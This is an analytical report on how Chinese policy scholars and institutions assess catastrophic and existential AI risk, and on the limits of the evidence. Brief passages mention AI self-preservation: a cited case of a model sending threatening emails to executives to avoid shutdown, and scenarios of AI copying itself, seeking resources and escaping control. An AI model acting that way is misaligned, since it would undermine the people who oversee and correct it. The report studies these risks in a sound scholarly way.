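# How Chinese policy scholars view catastrophic AI risk: what the evidence shows and cannot show

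## What are analysts trying to measure, and whose views count?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society, through misuse, accident or loss of control over the systems. Existential AI risk (生存风险) is the subset that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Western scientists have argued about both for years, but it is harder to establish whether Chinese experts are also worried. Researchers have produced a small literature on this question by counting and coding journal articles, running surveys, translating expert statements and tallying signatures on open letters.

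Analysts want to know what share of the Chinese scholars who write on AI policy think AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely they think it is, and how much priority they give the risk.

Much of the interest in Chinese views of AI risk comes from the American debate over slowing AI down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument common in conversations about AI safety: the United States has to slow down before a machine escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so the United States can't either. The claim that China won't slow down rests on a belief about how people in China see the technology. Thompson adds that many people who defend American strategy this way begin by saying they are not experts on China.

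### Share, likelihood and priority

A scholar can score high on one of these quantities and low on another. In a hypothetical group of 100 scholars, 90 put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1 percent and 10 put it at 50 percent. All 100 may say yes when asked whether AI "could" cause a catastrophe, but only 10 will say yes when asked whether the chance is above 10 percent. The mean estimate is 5.9 percent and the median is 1 percent. A journalist could accurately report any of these figures.

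A scholar's estimate of the probability of catastrophe also does not determine how much priority they give the risk. A scholar who puts the probability at 1 percent may still rank the risk first because so much is at stake. Another who puts it at 50 percent may think that governments can do nothing useful about it, or that falling behind the United States is the more urgent danger.

Statements by the computer scientist Wen Gao, who has directed a major Chinese AI laboratory, show that a scholar can consider advanced AI potentially catastrophic without expecting it soon. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, describes a 2021 paper in which Gao and several coauthors considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like ability, that improves itself until it far surpasses people. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote,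 the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility. The two statements are compatible, since the paper concerns what happens if AGI arrives and the talk concerns when, but an analyst would classify Gao as alarmed from the paper alone and as calm from the talk alone.

Priority is the hardest of the three to infer from a text. In September 2025 two bodies under China's internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that covers nearly thirty risks, from job losses to terrorists' use of AI to build weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat the relative importance of those risks as an open question and point out that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They also quote Hong Yanqing,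 a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who called the attention to extreme risks one of the framework's most important updates and wrote that it had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. Hong evidently thinks the subject belongs there, but his remark includes no estimate of probability and no ranking against the other risks.

### Which views exist, and how common each one is

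One article can show that a view exists. To show how common the view is, an analyst needs a population, the full group the study describes, and a denominator, the number to divide the count by. Suppose an analyst finds six scholars who have warned in print about loss of control. They would make up 10 percent of a field of 60 people, but only 0.5 percent of a field of 1,200.

The six may also be unusual because of selection, which is any process that makes some views more likely than others to enter the evidence. For example, a translator might choose a striking essay over a dull one, or a scholar might leave a politically awkward thought unwritten.

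Writers on China often move within a few lines between claims about the range of views and claims about their distribution. After Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". But in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report that some influential members of the AI policy community had, in conversation, expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down. A handful of conversations can support this claim about range. They also write that "much of" the Chinese tech and policy community appears sceptical, which is a claim about distribution. Putting a number on "much of" would require knowing the size of that community.

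Many of the sceptics in their article doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. A scholar can think catastrophe quite likely and a slowdown unworkable, so the number who oppose one is poor evidence of how many disbelieve in the risk.

### Who belongs to the population

A policy scholar here means a researcher in governance, law, international relations, ethics or security at a university or think tank, as distinct from a computer scientist. Tsinghua University in Beijing has two of the best-known centres, the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Fudan University in Shanghai has the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), and Peking University has the School of International Studies.

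The state's own think tanks form the other half of the field:

- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry
- the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS)
- the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which specialises in foreign affairs and security
- the Development Research Center (DRC) of the State Council, China's cabinet

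*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes CAICT and I-AIIG as especially influential, along with Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, Sun Ping of CASS, and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

Adding up the staff of these places would not give a usable denominator, because some people hold several posts and some authors work outside the famous centres. I-AIIG, for example, lists a vice dean who is also deputy director of CISS, so merging the two staff lists without checking names would count that person twice. Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, discuss an article on ChatGPT and national security by two authors from outside these centres: Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism at the Central University for Nationalities, and Yao Haolong, a master's student at Huaqiao University. A study that samples leading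 institutes would miss them, while one that samples journal articles would give them as much weight as any other pair of authors.

Creemers observes that when state-linked authors write about a new technology, they commonly describe its features, then its likely benefits and risks, and then advise officials on how to guide its use. Because a passage on risk is a normal part of such a paper, an analyst can infer little from it about how worried the author is.

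Most of the Chinese statements on catastrophic risk that English-language writers quote come from computer scientists, not policy scholars. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay rebutting the notion that nobody in China discusses the subject, draws on three people, all scientists. Sheehan writes in the 2024 article that momentum on AI safety built first within the elite technical community and only later gained some traction in top policy circles. If that is right, using scientists' statements from those years as evidence of policy scholars' views would overstate how concerned policy scholars were at the time.

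Policy scholars and computer scientists sometimes work at the same institute. Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, heads I-AIIG, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs its academic committee. A warning from Yao still counts as a computer scientist's warning, no matter which institute publishes it.

### How scholars' ideas reach the rules

Sheehan's research suggests that Chinese officials draw on professors' views when writing AI rules, which gives outsiders more reason to pay attention to those views. Sheehan traced the terms and provisions of finished regulations back to their origins and arrived at a four-layer "policy funnel". In the first layer, events create a problem. In the second, Xi Jinping's priorities and Communist Party ideology shape how officials understand it. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, scientists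 and companies argue over what to do, within political limits that tighten as a topic becomes more sensitive. In the fourth, party and state bodies write the rule. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers before anything is final.

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes how research on food delivery workers contributed to regulation. In 2020 a magazine article drew on studies by Chinese labour sociologists to describe how algorithms set the workers' routes and delivery times and put them in danger. The article went viral, and within a year the public outcry had led regulators to include provisions on worker scheduling in their rules for recommendation algorithms. Because this harm was visible and had angered readers, the case does not establish that a warning about a future catastrophe would influence regulation in the same way.

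Sheehan notes that academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas company executives often dominate the American debate. Xue Lan, for example, chairs the National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. One scholar in that position may affect the rules more than fifty lecturers do. Analysts should therefore weight scholars by their access to officials when forecasting Chinese policy, but count them equally when describing the profession.

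### One word for safety and security

After choosing whose views to count, an analyst still has to work out what those people mean. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same"), Zhao (2026), a cyber security researcher at Wuhan University, borrows a distinction in which safety concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao gives the example of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name marked a turn towards national security and criminal misuse, and a translator who uses *anquan* for both words loses that change. Zhao wants technical authors to write *anbao* (安保) for security from now on, but that will not help analysts who are coding articles from earlier years.

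Senior party leaders have said for years that China must "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable" (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控), and a scholar might well repeat the phrase in an introduction. One coder could read *anquan* as safety and "controllable" as human control over the machine, and file the article under loss of control. Another could file it under geopolitics, taking *anquan* to mean national security and "controllable" to mean China's command of its own technology. Sheehan judged from context that the leaders meant something close to the second reading. If 200 articles in a sample of 1,000 contained the phrase and offered no other clue, the choice of coder would change the measured share of worried articles by 20 percentage points.

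The surrounding text sometimes helps clarify what *anquan* means. When a party plenum called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, the clause came after food and drug safety and biosafety, and online content had a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. Later official commentary made that reading less certain. One explainer covered employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily* came closer to the risks of frontier models.

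Specialists can read the same document in opposite ways. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Scott Singer (2025) interpreted it as a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025) objected that ten of the signatories contributed to official standards, issued a few months later, that list violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 safety and security risks. Colville offers strong evidence of what a company must do to launch a model legally in China, but weaker evidence of which dangers most worry the company's own researchers.

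"Loss of control" (失控), meaning here that AI systems act beyond effective human control, is no easier to code. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, set up a joint working group on terminology that first met in August 2023 (CISS, 2023). They continued the work in their Track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting of experts from different countries. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms in Munich in February 2025, and each supplied its own definitions for nine.

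Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the entry on loss of control in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) and reported that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Li proposed defining it as a system failing to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or humans being unable to effectively oversee it and intervene. This definition sets no threshold of harm, so a delivery robot that repeatedly takes a wrong turn would meet the first condition. The existing uses of the phrase that Li collected differ considerably.

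| What 失控 refers to | Source of the usage | How it fits the definitions used here |
|---|---|---|
| AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control | Framework 2.0 | Loss of control, and catastrophic |
| An AI agent departs from its set behaviour, with unpredictable physical consequences | A white paper on AI agents | Loss of control if people cannot stop it; catastrophic only if the harm is vast |
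| Extremists use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons | Framework 2.0 | Catastrophic, but through misuse |

A search for 失控 in CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic journals, cannot separate these senses. Somebody has to read the articles and apply a written rule. This is the core of content analysis, in which researchers sort a defined body of texts into categories and count the results.

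Searching for "existential risk" brings in authors describing other people's fears. A commentary on the CISS website, for example, presents "existential risks" from "frontier models" as the American emphasis and contrasts it with China's argument that AI safety is a global public good. A keyword search would count this commentary as a Chinese text on existential risk, although the author doesn't say in the passage whether the risk is real.

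## What positions do Chinese policy scholars take in print?

In articles and reports from 2025 and 2026, Chinese policy scholars take at least five positions on catastrophic AI risk. Some treat superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to human existence. Some accept that people could lose control of AI but rank other problems higher for now. One national-security specialist discusses loss of control together with the danger that great powers will misjudge each other. Some ask who gains from defining the risk, and others complain that talk of doomsday draws attention away from present problems. The scholars rarely say how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen.

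### Superintelligence as a threat to human existence

Yang Qingfeng is a professor at Fudan University's Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future and a researcher at CGAIG. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) distinguishes the "existential problem" that philosophers discuss from the "ontological risk" that social scientists discuss and the "catastrophic risk" that scientists discuss. Only the last clearly matches catastrophic AI risk as this report defines it. Yang's group later explained ontological risk as a change in how people exist and live, which could happen without anyone dying.

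Yang then reviews ways of dealing with catastrophic risk. One is superalignment, or getting a superintelligent system to share human values. Yang thinks it has a solid logical basis but requires the weak to defeat the strong. Another is to feed AI models synthetic data until their performance collapses, which would slow the arrival of superintelligence. Yang's own proposal is that a superintelligence should treat "humans as ends" as its supreme principle. It would then shut down when people ordered it to, rather than talk them out of it or copy itself to survive. Yang evidently takes loss of control seriously, but the proposal assumes that the machine already accepts this principle, and getting a machine to accept a principle is the hard part of alignment. The article's abstract contains no probability or date.

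Yang and eleven co-writers wrote *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) for a forum at the World AI Conference in a report dated June 2026. Risk assessors normally identify a danger, estimate its likelihood and severity, and then choose controls. The report argues that this method fails for artificial superintelligence (ASI) because the dangers grow out of people's continuing dealings with AI, which change the people themselves. It concludes that the probabilities "cannot be reasonably estimated", so it doesn't show how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is.

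The argument depends on superintelligence being a break with earlier AI, because if it were only a stronger version of today's tools, assessors could extend today's methods to cover it. Yang's 2025 article *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI") compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracked without splitting apart. One crack appears when AI changes from a tool into an agent, and another when it can know things in its own right.

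Yang and colleagues call the new kind of danger "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. He describes people as living inside shared spaces that shape them, from the "bubble" of a couple to the "globe" of a nation. The paper's main example is an American man who formed an emotional bond with Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues see the case as a distorted bubble in which a machine took the place of a loved one.

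The chatbot case involves one man's death, which is not a catastrophe in the sense of mass death, yet the same report describes ASI risk as "existential". Someone coding the report by that word alone would put the chatbot case in the same category as human extinction. Elsewhere, the group asks whether humanity can "retain overall control" in the face of superintelligent systems, which is a question about loss of control in the ordinary sense.

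On timing, they cite two laboratory heads. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has predicted that AGI may arrive within five years, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory considers it imminent. Neither forecast gives a date for a disaster. CGAIG's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a notice for Yang's book, includes an endorsement acknowledging that scientists disagree about whether superintelligence is imminent.

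The group fears superintelligence but does not oppose AI development. They write that the ultimate purpose of their approach to AI ethics is to build "a country strong in science and technology", and they sort ethical issues by whether they hold innovation back or encourage it. They propose a kind of contract between people and machines, under which an AI system would suspend a decision when values conflict and pass it to humans. Yang (2026), in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), even suggests that superintelligence might help solve deep questions about existence.

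The June report lists nine expert advisers, from institutions including CASS, Peking University and Renmin University. People who advise on a text do not necessarily agree with it, so being listed is not enough to count them as worried scholars.

Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025), both professors at Peking University, use "existential" in a similarly broad sense. Their article, *人工智能与国际关系学* ("AI and the Study of International Relations"), appeared in a group of articles on AI in the third 2025 issue of the university's journal 国际政治研究 ("International Politics Studies"). They argue that existential risk from AI, which they describe as a risk to civilisation as a whole, should become a core question for their discipline. Their examples are trading algorithms that set off a global economic crisis and autonomous weapons that escalate a war beyond anyone's control.

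For Tang and Pang, existence means more than biological survival. They hold that human nature consists of *ren* (仁, benevolence) and *zhi* (智, the wisdom to judge what is right in a particular situation), and they fear that people who let AI make their daily choices will gradually lose both. Humanity could survive in good health and still suffer this loss, so a coder would have to judge whether it counts as a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and therefore as existential risk in the usual sense. Tang and Pang base their argument on how much is at stake and give no probabilities or dates. Their claim about priority concerns what scholars of international relations should study. They do not say what the government should do first.

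### Real, but a lower priority for now

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, comes closest to giving an estimate. Its 58-page report of November 2025 ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Concordia AI, which tracks Chinese work on AI safety, summarised the ranking in issue 24 of its newsletter, AI Safety in China.

| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's reasons |
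|---|---|---|
| High | Serious risks that already appear in current systems | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Likely, with mature technology, but less severe |
| Medium to low | AGI becoming self-aware or escaping human control | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | For example, uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | Limited threat so far |

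The judgement that loss of control is unlikely applies only to the near term, so someone could accept the ranking and still believe that AI will probably cause a catastrophe by 2060. "Low" could also mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. Because likelihood and technological maturity are two of the three criteria, loss of control would move up the list as AI improved. For now, CAICT recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

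CAICT's published tests focus on more immediate dangers. Alongside the ranking, it released results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. People without expertise could use the models to generate working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. CAICT rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. The report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those risks in public. An analyst who read only the report would underestimate how much attention CAICT's leadership gives those risks.

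In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes a change in CAICT's safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. In April 2024 the benchmark covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but a May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. This change fits the ranking, though hallucination is also much easier to measure than a desire for power. Ding also notes that the report's four authors have ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how officials and their advisers sort these risks than of what university scholars think.

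Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS who led one of two expert drafts of a Chinese AI law, cites scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. In a journal essay described in the same issue of AI Safety in China, Zhou proposes a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions.

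The safety valve is a precaution, like fire insurance. An analyst can infer from it that Zhou thinks the danger possible and very serious, but not how likely Zhou thinks it is or when it might occur. Extreme risk is also a side issue in the essay, which is mainly a case for a comprehensive AI law. Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one.

Zhou and Zhang Linghan, with co-authors who include employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, make the point more mildly in the American journal *Science*. According to issue 23 of AI Safety in China, they argue that China's rules favour innovation by exempting research and open-source models. They also warn that misuse of open-source models could bring "extreme risks" and suggest "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced ones.

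Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains party officials, also calls for worst-case planning, along with safety thresholds and backup systems. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), uses an AI "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for what designers have to prevent. The metaphor conveys how bad Weng thinks an accident could be, but the abstract gives no odds or dates.

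### Rivalry and the power to define risk

Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cyber security at CICIR, a think tank for foreign affairs and security. According to issue 23 of AI Safety in China, Li warned of two global dangers in an interview about US-China technological competition. The first is that people could lose control of advanced AI that learns by itself. The second is that governments facing an uncertain technology could misjudge one another and, without good crisis management, slide into a confrontation they can't stop.

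Li sharply criticized the United States in the same interview, saying that Washington sees China's rise as a "tech war". A scholar can regard both AI and American policy as dangerous. The newsletter's summary does not indicate which worried Li more, or how likely or near Li thought either danger was.

Xiao Xi, dean of the School of International and Public Affairs at Jilin University, describes how terrorists could cause a catastrophe by using an AI model whose safeguards have been removed to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials. Xiao argues that rivalry between great powers weakens the trust that countries need to prevent this, and notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding means of verification. The summary of Xiao's views in issue 24 of AI Safety in China includes no probability or date for such a catastrophe. According to the summary, Xiao also expects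 AI to improve early warning of biological threats.

Experts have repeatedly told governments that AI could threaten human survival, but governments have kept competing. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, an associate research fellow at CISS, asks why the prospect of extinction hasn't brought countries together if the threat is real.

Dong argues that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. Nobody can prove whether the greatest risk is mass unemployment, discrimination by algorithms or a superintelligent takeover, so each party promotes the definition that suits it. Americans emphasise the most advanced models, which makes American companies look like "essential partners in control". Europeans emphasise ethics, where they can build on their experience of regulating data. Dong applies the same reasoning to China, whose description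 of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance, and to companies that choose safety tests favourable to their own products.

Dong still writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality" and wants technical research and contingency plans whatever definition people adopt. The article gives no probability or date for any of the dangers it lists. It would be hard to classify as either "worried" or "unworried."

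Another possible explanation is that governments believe in the danger but compete anyway, because each fears what will happen if its rival gets ahead. Dong treats nuclear weapons as the model of a clear, objective danger, yet the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of them. Continued competition over AI is therefore weak evidence that governments disagree about the risk.

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, offers a more systematic explanation in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism", 2025), published in the same issue of 国际政治研究 as Tang and Pang's article. Qi sorts AI risks by how severe they are and how easily people can identify them. Qi argues that countries tend to cooperate on dangers they can identify, and will do so even without much trust if those dangers are also severe. When a danger is severe but hard to identify, as with AI that takes part in military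 command, each side doubts the other's intentions and they may fall into an arms race.

Loss of control seems to belong in the same category as military command, since it might emerge only after an AI system has been in use for a long time. If so, Qi's theory predicts that this risk will divide countries even if all of them take it seriously.

Qi deliberately bases "risk level" only on the severity of the harm, not its probability. The "higher risk" category includes military accidents and power grid failures, but also leaks of medical records and faulty diagnoses. "High risk" in this article is therefore not a synonym for catastrophic risk.

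### The nuclear comparison

*跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), another article in the same issue, rejects the idea that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who wrote it, are associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The people they criticize include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants to restrict the spread of the most advanced AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who in 2023 called for an AI regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

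Su and Jia point out that nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large facilities, which inspectors can watch. AI spreads through open-source software and becomes valuable as people find many uses for it, so they think it is more like solar power in this respect. A nuclear inspector also knows what a bomb does but may not know who is building one, whereas no one can say in advance what the dangers of AI are or where they will appear. Su and Jia call this lack of knowledge about AI "common ignorance" (共同无知).

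Su and Jia conclude that controls copied from nuclear policy would hold back useful AI and might miss the real dangers. They also object to the Cold War thinking that comes with the nuclear comparison. They argue that the United States and China depend on each other economically in a way the Cold War rivals did not, and that describing them as nuclear-style adversaries could push them into a race. They cite the American export controls of January 2025, which aimed to keep advanced chips and models from China, as a product of this thinking.

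They think the comparison has exaggerated the dangers of AI and frightened the public. They want scholars to calm people down, and suggest comparing AI with electricity or the steam engine instead. They also warn that if every discussion centres on superintelligence or doomsday scenarios, more realistic present problems will go unnoticed. They object to this emphasis but do not argue that a catastrophe is impossible.

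If the dangers of AI are unforeseeable, as Su and Jia argue, then nobody can know that other people have exaggerated them. Their case against nuclear-style control is stronger than their case against the fear that motivates it. They give no probability or date for a catastrophe, and their argument implies that nobody could.

Su and Jia quote Pang Xun, who co-wrote the article on human nature, as saying that questions of risk are political, not technical. Pang still regards AI as a risk to civilisation. Like Dong, Pang thinks politics plays a part in how people talk about risk but does not dismiss the danger for that reason.

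Some scholars are apparently more dismissive of superintelligence. In the 2026 article, Yang reports that some call it a new form of rhetoric or a sign that the subject is turning into entertainment. Yang agrees that there is a real problem with how industry and the media promote superintelligence, but thinks that dwelling on it leads the debate astray. Yang's one-line summary of these opponents establishes that they exist, but they could think superintelligence is hype and still fear a catastrophe from, say, engineered viruses.

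### Doubts about AI's economic promise

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, collects doubts about AI from Chinese academics, officials and executives. Most of them concern money and jobs. Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warns that local governments' tax breaks and investments could create overcapacity. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University argues that heavy investment in AI has not raised productivity across the economy. Cai Fang of CASS worries that industrial robots are displacing workers, and Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University, complains that enthusiasts exaggerate isolated successes.

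In Fu's quotations, none of these people argues that AI could not cause a catastrophe. Economic doubts about AI are weak evidence of how dangerous a person thinks it is. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped may also think it too weak to be dangerous, but Cai's worry about jobs assumes that machines work well enough to replace people. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, calls the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Zhu complains that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have drawn attention away from basic research.

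Fu's list also includes two scientists who warn about extreme risks. Andrew Yao has spoken of "existential risks" from large language models, citing a case in which a model tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening emails to company executives. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences fears that AGI will surpass human intelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts an interview in which Zeng discusses why safety should be the top priority. Counting everyone on Fu's list as a sceptic about catastrophe would misclassify Yao and Zeng.

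These texts show that all five positions exist, but not how common each one is. A fifth of the field might support Yang's position, or only a few philosophers might, with nearly everyone else agreeing with CAICT's ranking.

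## What do translation and tracking projects capture?

CAICT's ranking, Zhou Hui's "safety valve" and Li Yan's warning that great powers could misjudge each other all reached English-language readers through a newsletter from Concordia AI. Outsiders who can't read Chinese depend on projects like this one, in which someone searches for texts, selects a few, translates the important passages and summarises them. Some views get through each step more easily than others.

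Suppose Chinese scholars publish 1,000 articles on AI governance in a year and 30 of them warn of a catastrophe. An editor searches for "artificial general intelligence" and finds 100 articles, including 25 of the 30 warnings, because people who fear a catastrophe often write about AGI. The editor has time to translate ten articles and picks eight of the warnings because readers will find them more interesting than proposals on data licensing. Warnings then make up 3 percent of the literature, 25 percent of the search results and 80 percent of the translations. Even if every translation is accurate, a reader can't work back from 80 percent to 3 percent without knowing how many articles of each kind the editor passed over. None of the projects below gives such figures for expert opinion.

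Translators and summarisers also affect what readers see. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia write "AI safety/security" wherever the Chinese term is ambiguous, so readers can see the ambiguity. They also summarise an article by an engineer on a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The engineer wrote that loss of control could be an existential risk for humanity, but the article was mainly about political, military, cyber and economic security. The summary includes both points in one sentence, and repeating only the first half would make a passing remark look like the engineer's main concern.

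### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that calls itself the only social enterprise in China focused on AI safety and governance. Besides the newsletter, it runs Chinese Perspectives, a website of translated articles by experts, and publishes long overviews of the field titled *State of AI Safety in China*. A forum post, *new report on the state of ai safety in china*, reproduces the executive summary of the first edition, from October 2023. In the summary, Concordia describes foreign understanding of Chinese thinking on AI safety as limited and says it wants to close the gap. Examples are enough for that purpose, because even ten worried professors would disprove the belief that nobody in China worries about advanced AI, regardless of what other professors think.

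Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, mostly follows events. It published twelve posts between 22 May and 29 October 2026, and most of the headlines were about regulators, summits, conferences or Concordia's own tests of AI models. Only one headline reported what Chinese experts thought, and it was about the new AI talks between China and the United States.

Concordia's editors report signs of low concern as well as alarm. For example, they gave CAICT's low ranking for loss of control a prominent place in their newsletter, AI Safety in China. But the newsletter only includes scholars who say something about AI safety. It would leave out someone who publishes ten papers on copyright and labour law and never mentions catastrophic risk, even though that silence would be useful evidence about priorities.

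Seniority improves a speaker's chances of coverage. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference included among its main items Zheng Nanning's warning that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself. It identified Zheng as the expert who had briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, on AI that April. A lecturer at a provincial university could have given the same warning there without being included.

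In their spring 2024 overview, Zhou, Ng and Tse identified key technical research groups using an explicit rule that another analyst could apply to check the result. They collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models and some dangerous specialised ones. A group counted as "key" if one of its members was among each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified. Output rose to nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, from an average of six a month over the previous seven.

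They set no comparable rule for expert opinion. They grouped notable statements by theme and reported that "a small but influential group" of Chinese experts had agreed with foreign scholars on "red lines" for AI. They also described calls for companies and governments to spend a minimum share of research money on safety, an idea they said had been almost absent from Chinese debate before. Several experts wanted companies to devote 10 to 20 percent of their staff or funding to safety. Policy advisers had also begun to write about AI and biological weapons. In January 2024, for example, a researcher at the State Council's DRC discussed the biosecurity risks of language models and of AI tools for biological design.

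The authors also noticed that warnings had begun to appear in venues for party officials as well as at scientific conferences. In November and December 2023, Wen Gao published articles in two newspapers, one under the Central Party School and one under the party's Publicity Department. Gao wrote that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for safe, controllable and aligned systems. Song-Chun Zhu raised the danger of losing control of AGI in a speech to delegates of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), China's top political advisory body. Zhu also talked about China's competitive advantages and about giving machines a "heart", meaning a system of values that matches human norms.

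Other sources give a different impression of both scientists. Gao told the Shanghai conference in July 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility, and Fu's collection of AI sceptics includes Zhu as a critic of the fashion for large language models. Fu and Concordia each found a genuine statement by Zhu, but Fu was looking for doubts about the industry and Concordia for concern about safety.

The expert-views chapter names eleven people. Eight are computer scientists or technology executives, one directs a centre for biosafety research, and one, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Only Xue Lan is clearly a policy scholar. The chapter is good evidence that some prominent Chinese figures took extreme risks seriously in early 2024, but it contains very little about policy scholars.

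Concordia released the 2026 edition on 14 July, along with an interactive website. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had co-written about one paper in ten. The field has grown, but a count of technical papers can't show whether policy scholars have become more worried. It is also an uncertain guide to whether the scientists themselves fear catastrophe, because the 2024 dataset included work on watermarking and deepfake detection.

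Concordia also takes part in the field it describes. In the 2024 edition, it disclosed that it advises on AI safety policy in China and has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said it had no affiliation with or funding from any government or political group, and that its dealings with those companies were unrelated to the report. It also serves as deputy chief expert on a safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, which four central government departments oversee. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that the Shanghai laboratory worked with Concordia on a strategy for reducing AI risks. Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, spoke about frontier AI at a forum Concordia organised in Shanghai in summer 2026.

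These ties give Concordia's staff access that few foreign analysts have, but also reasons to stay on good terms with the people they write about and to present the field as lively. The 2024 edition still includes some unflattering findings. It reports no apparent focus on frontier safety among China's top leaders, and says that three laboratories had done little about frontier risks in their new models. It also says that Ant Group's claim that nearly 20 percent of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics was difficult to verify.

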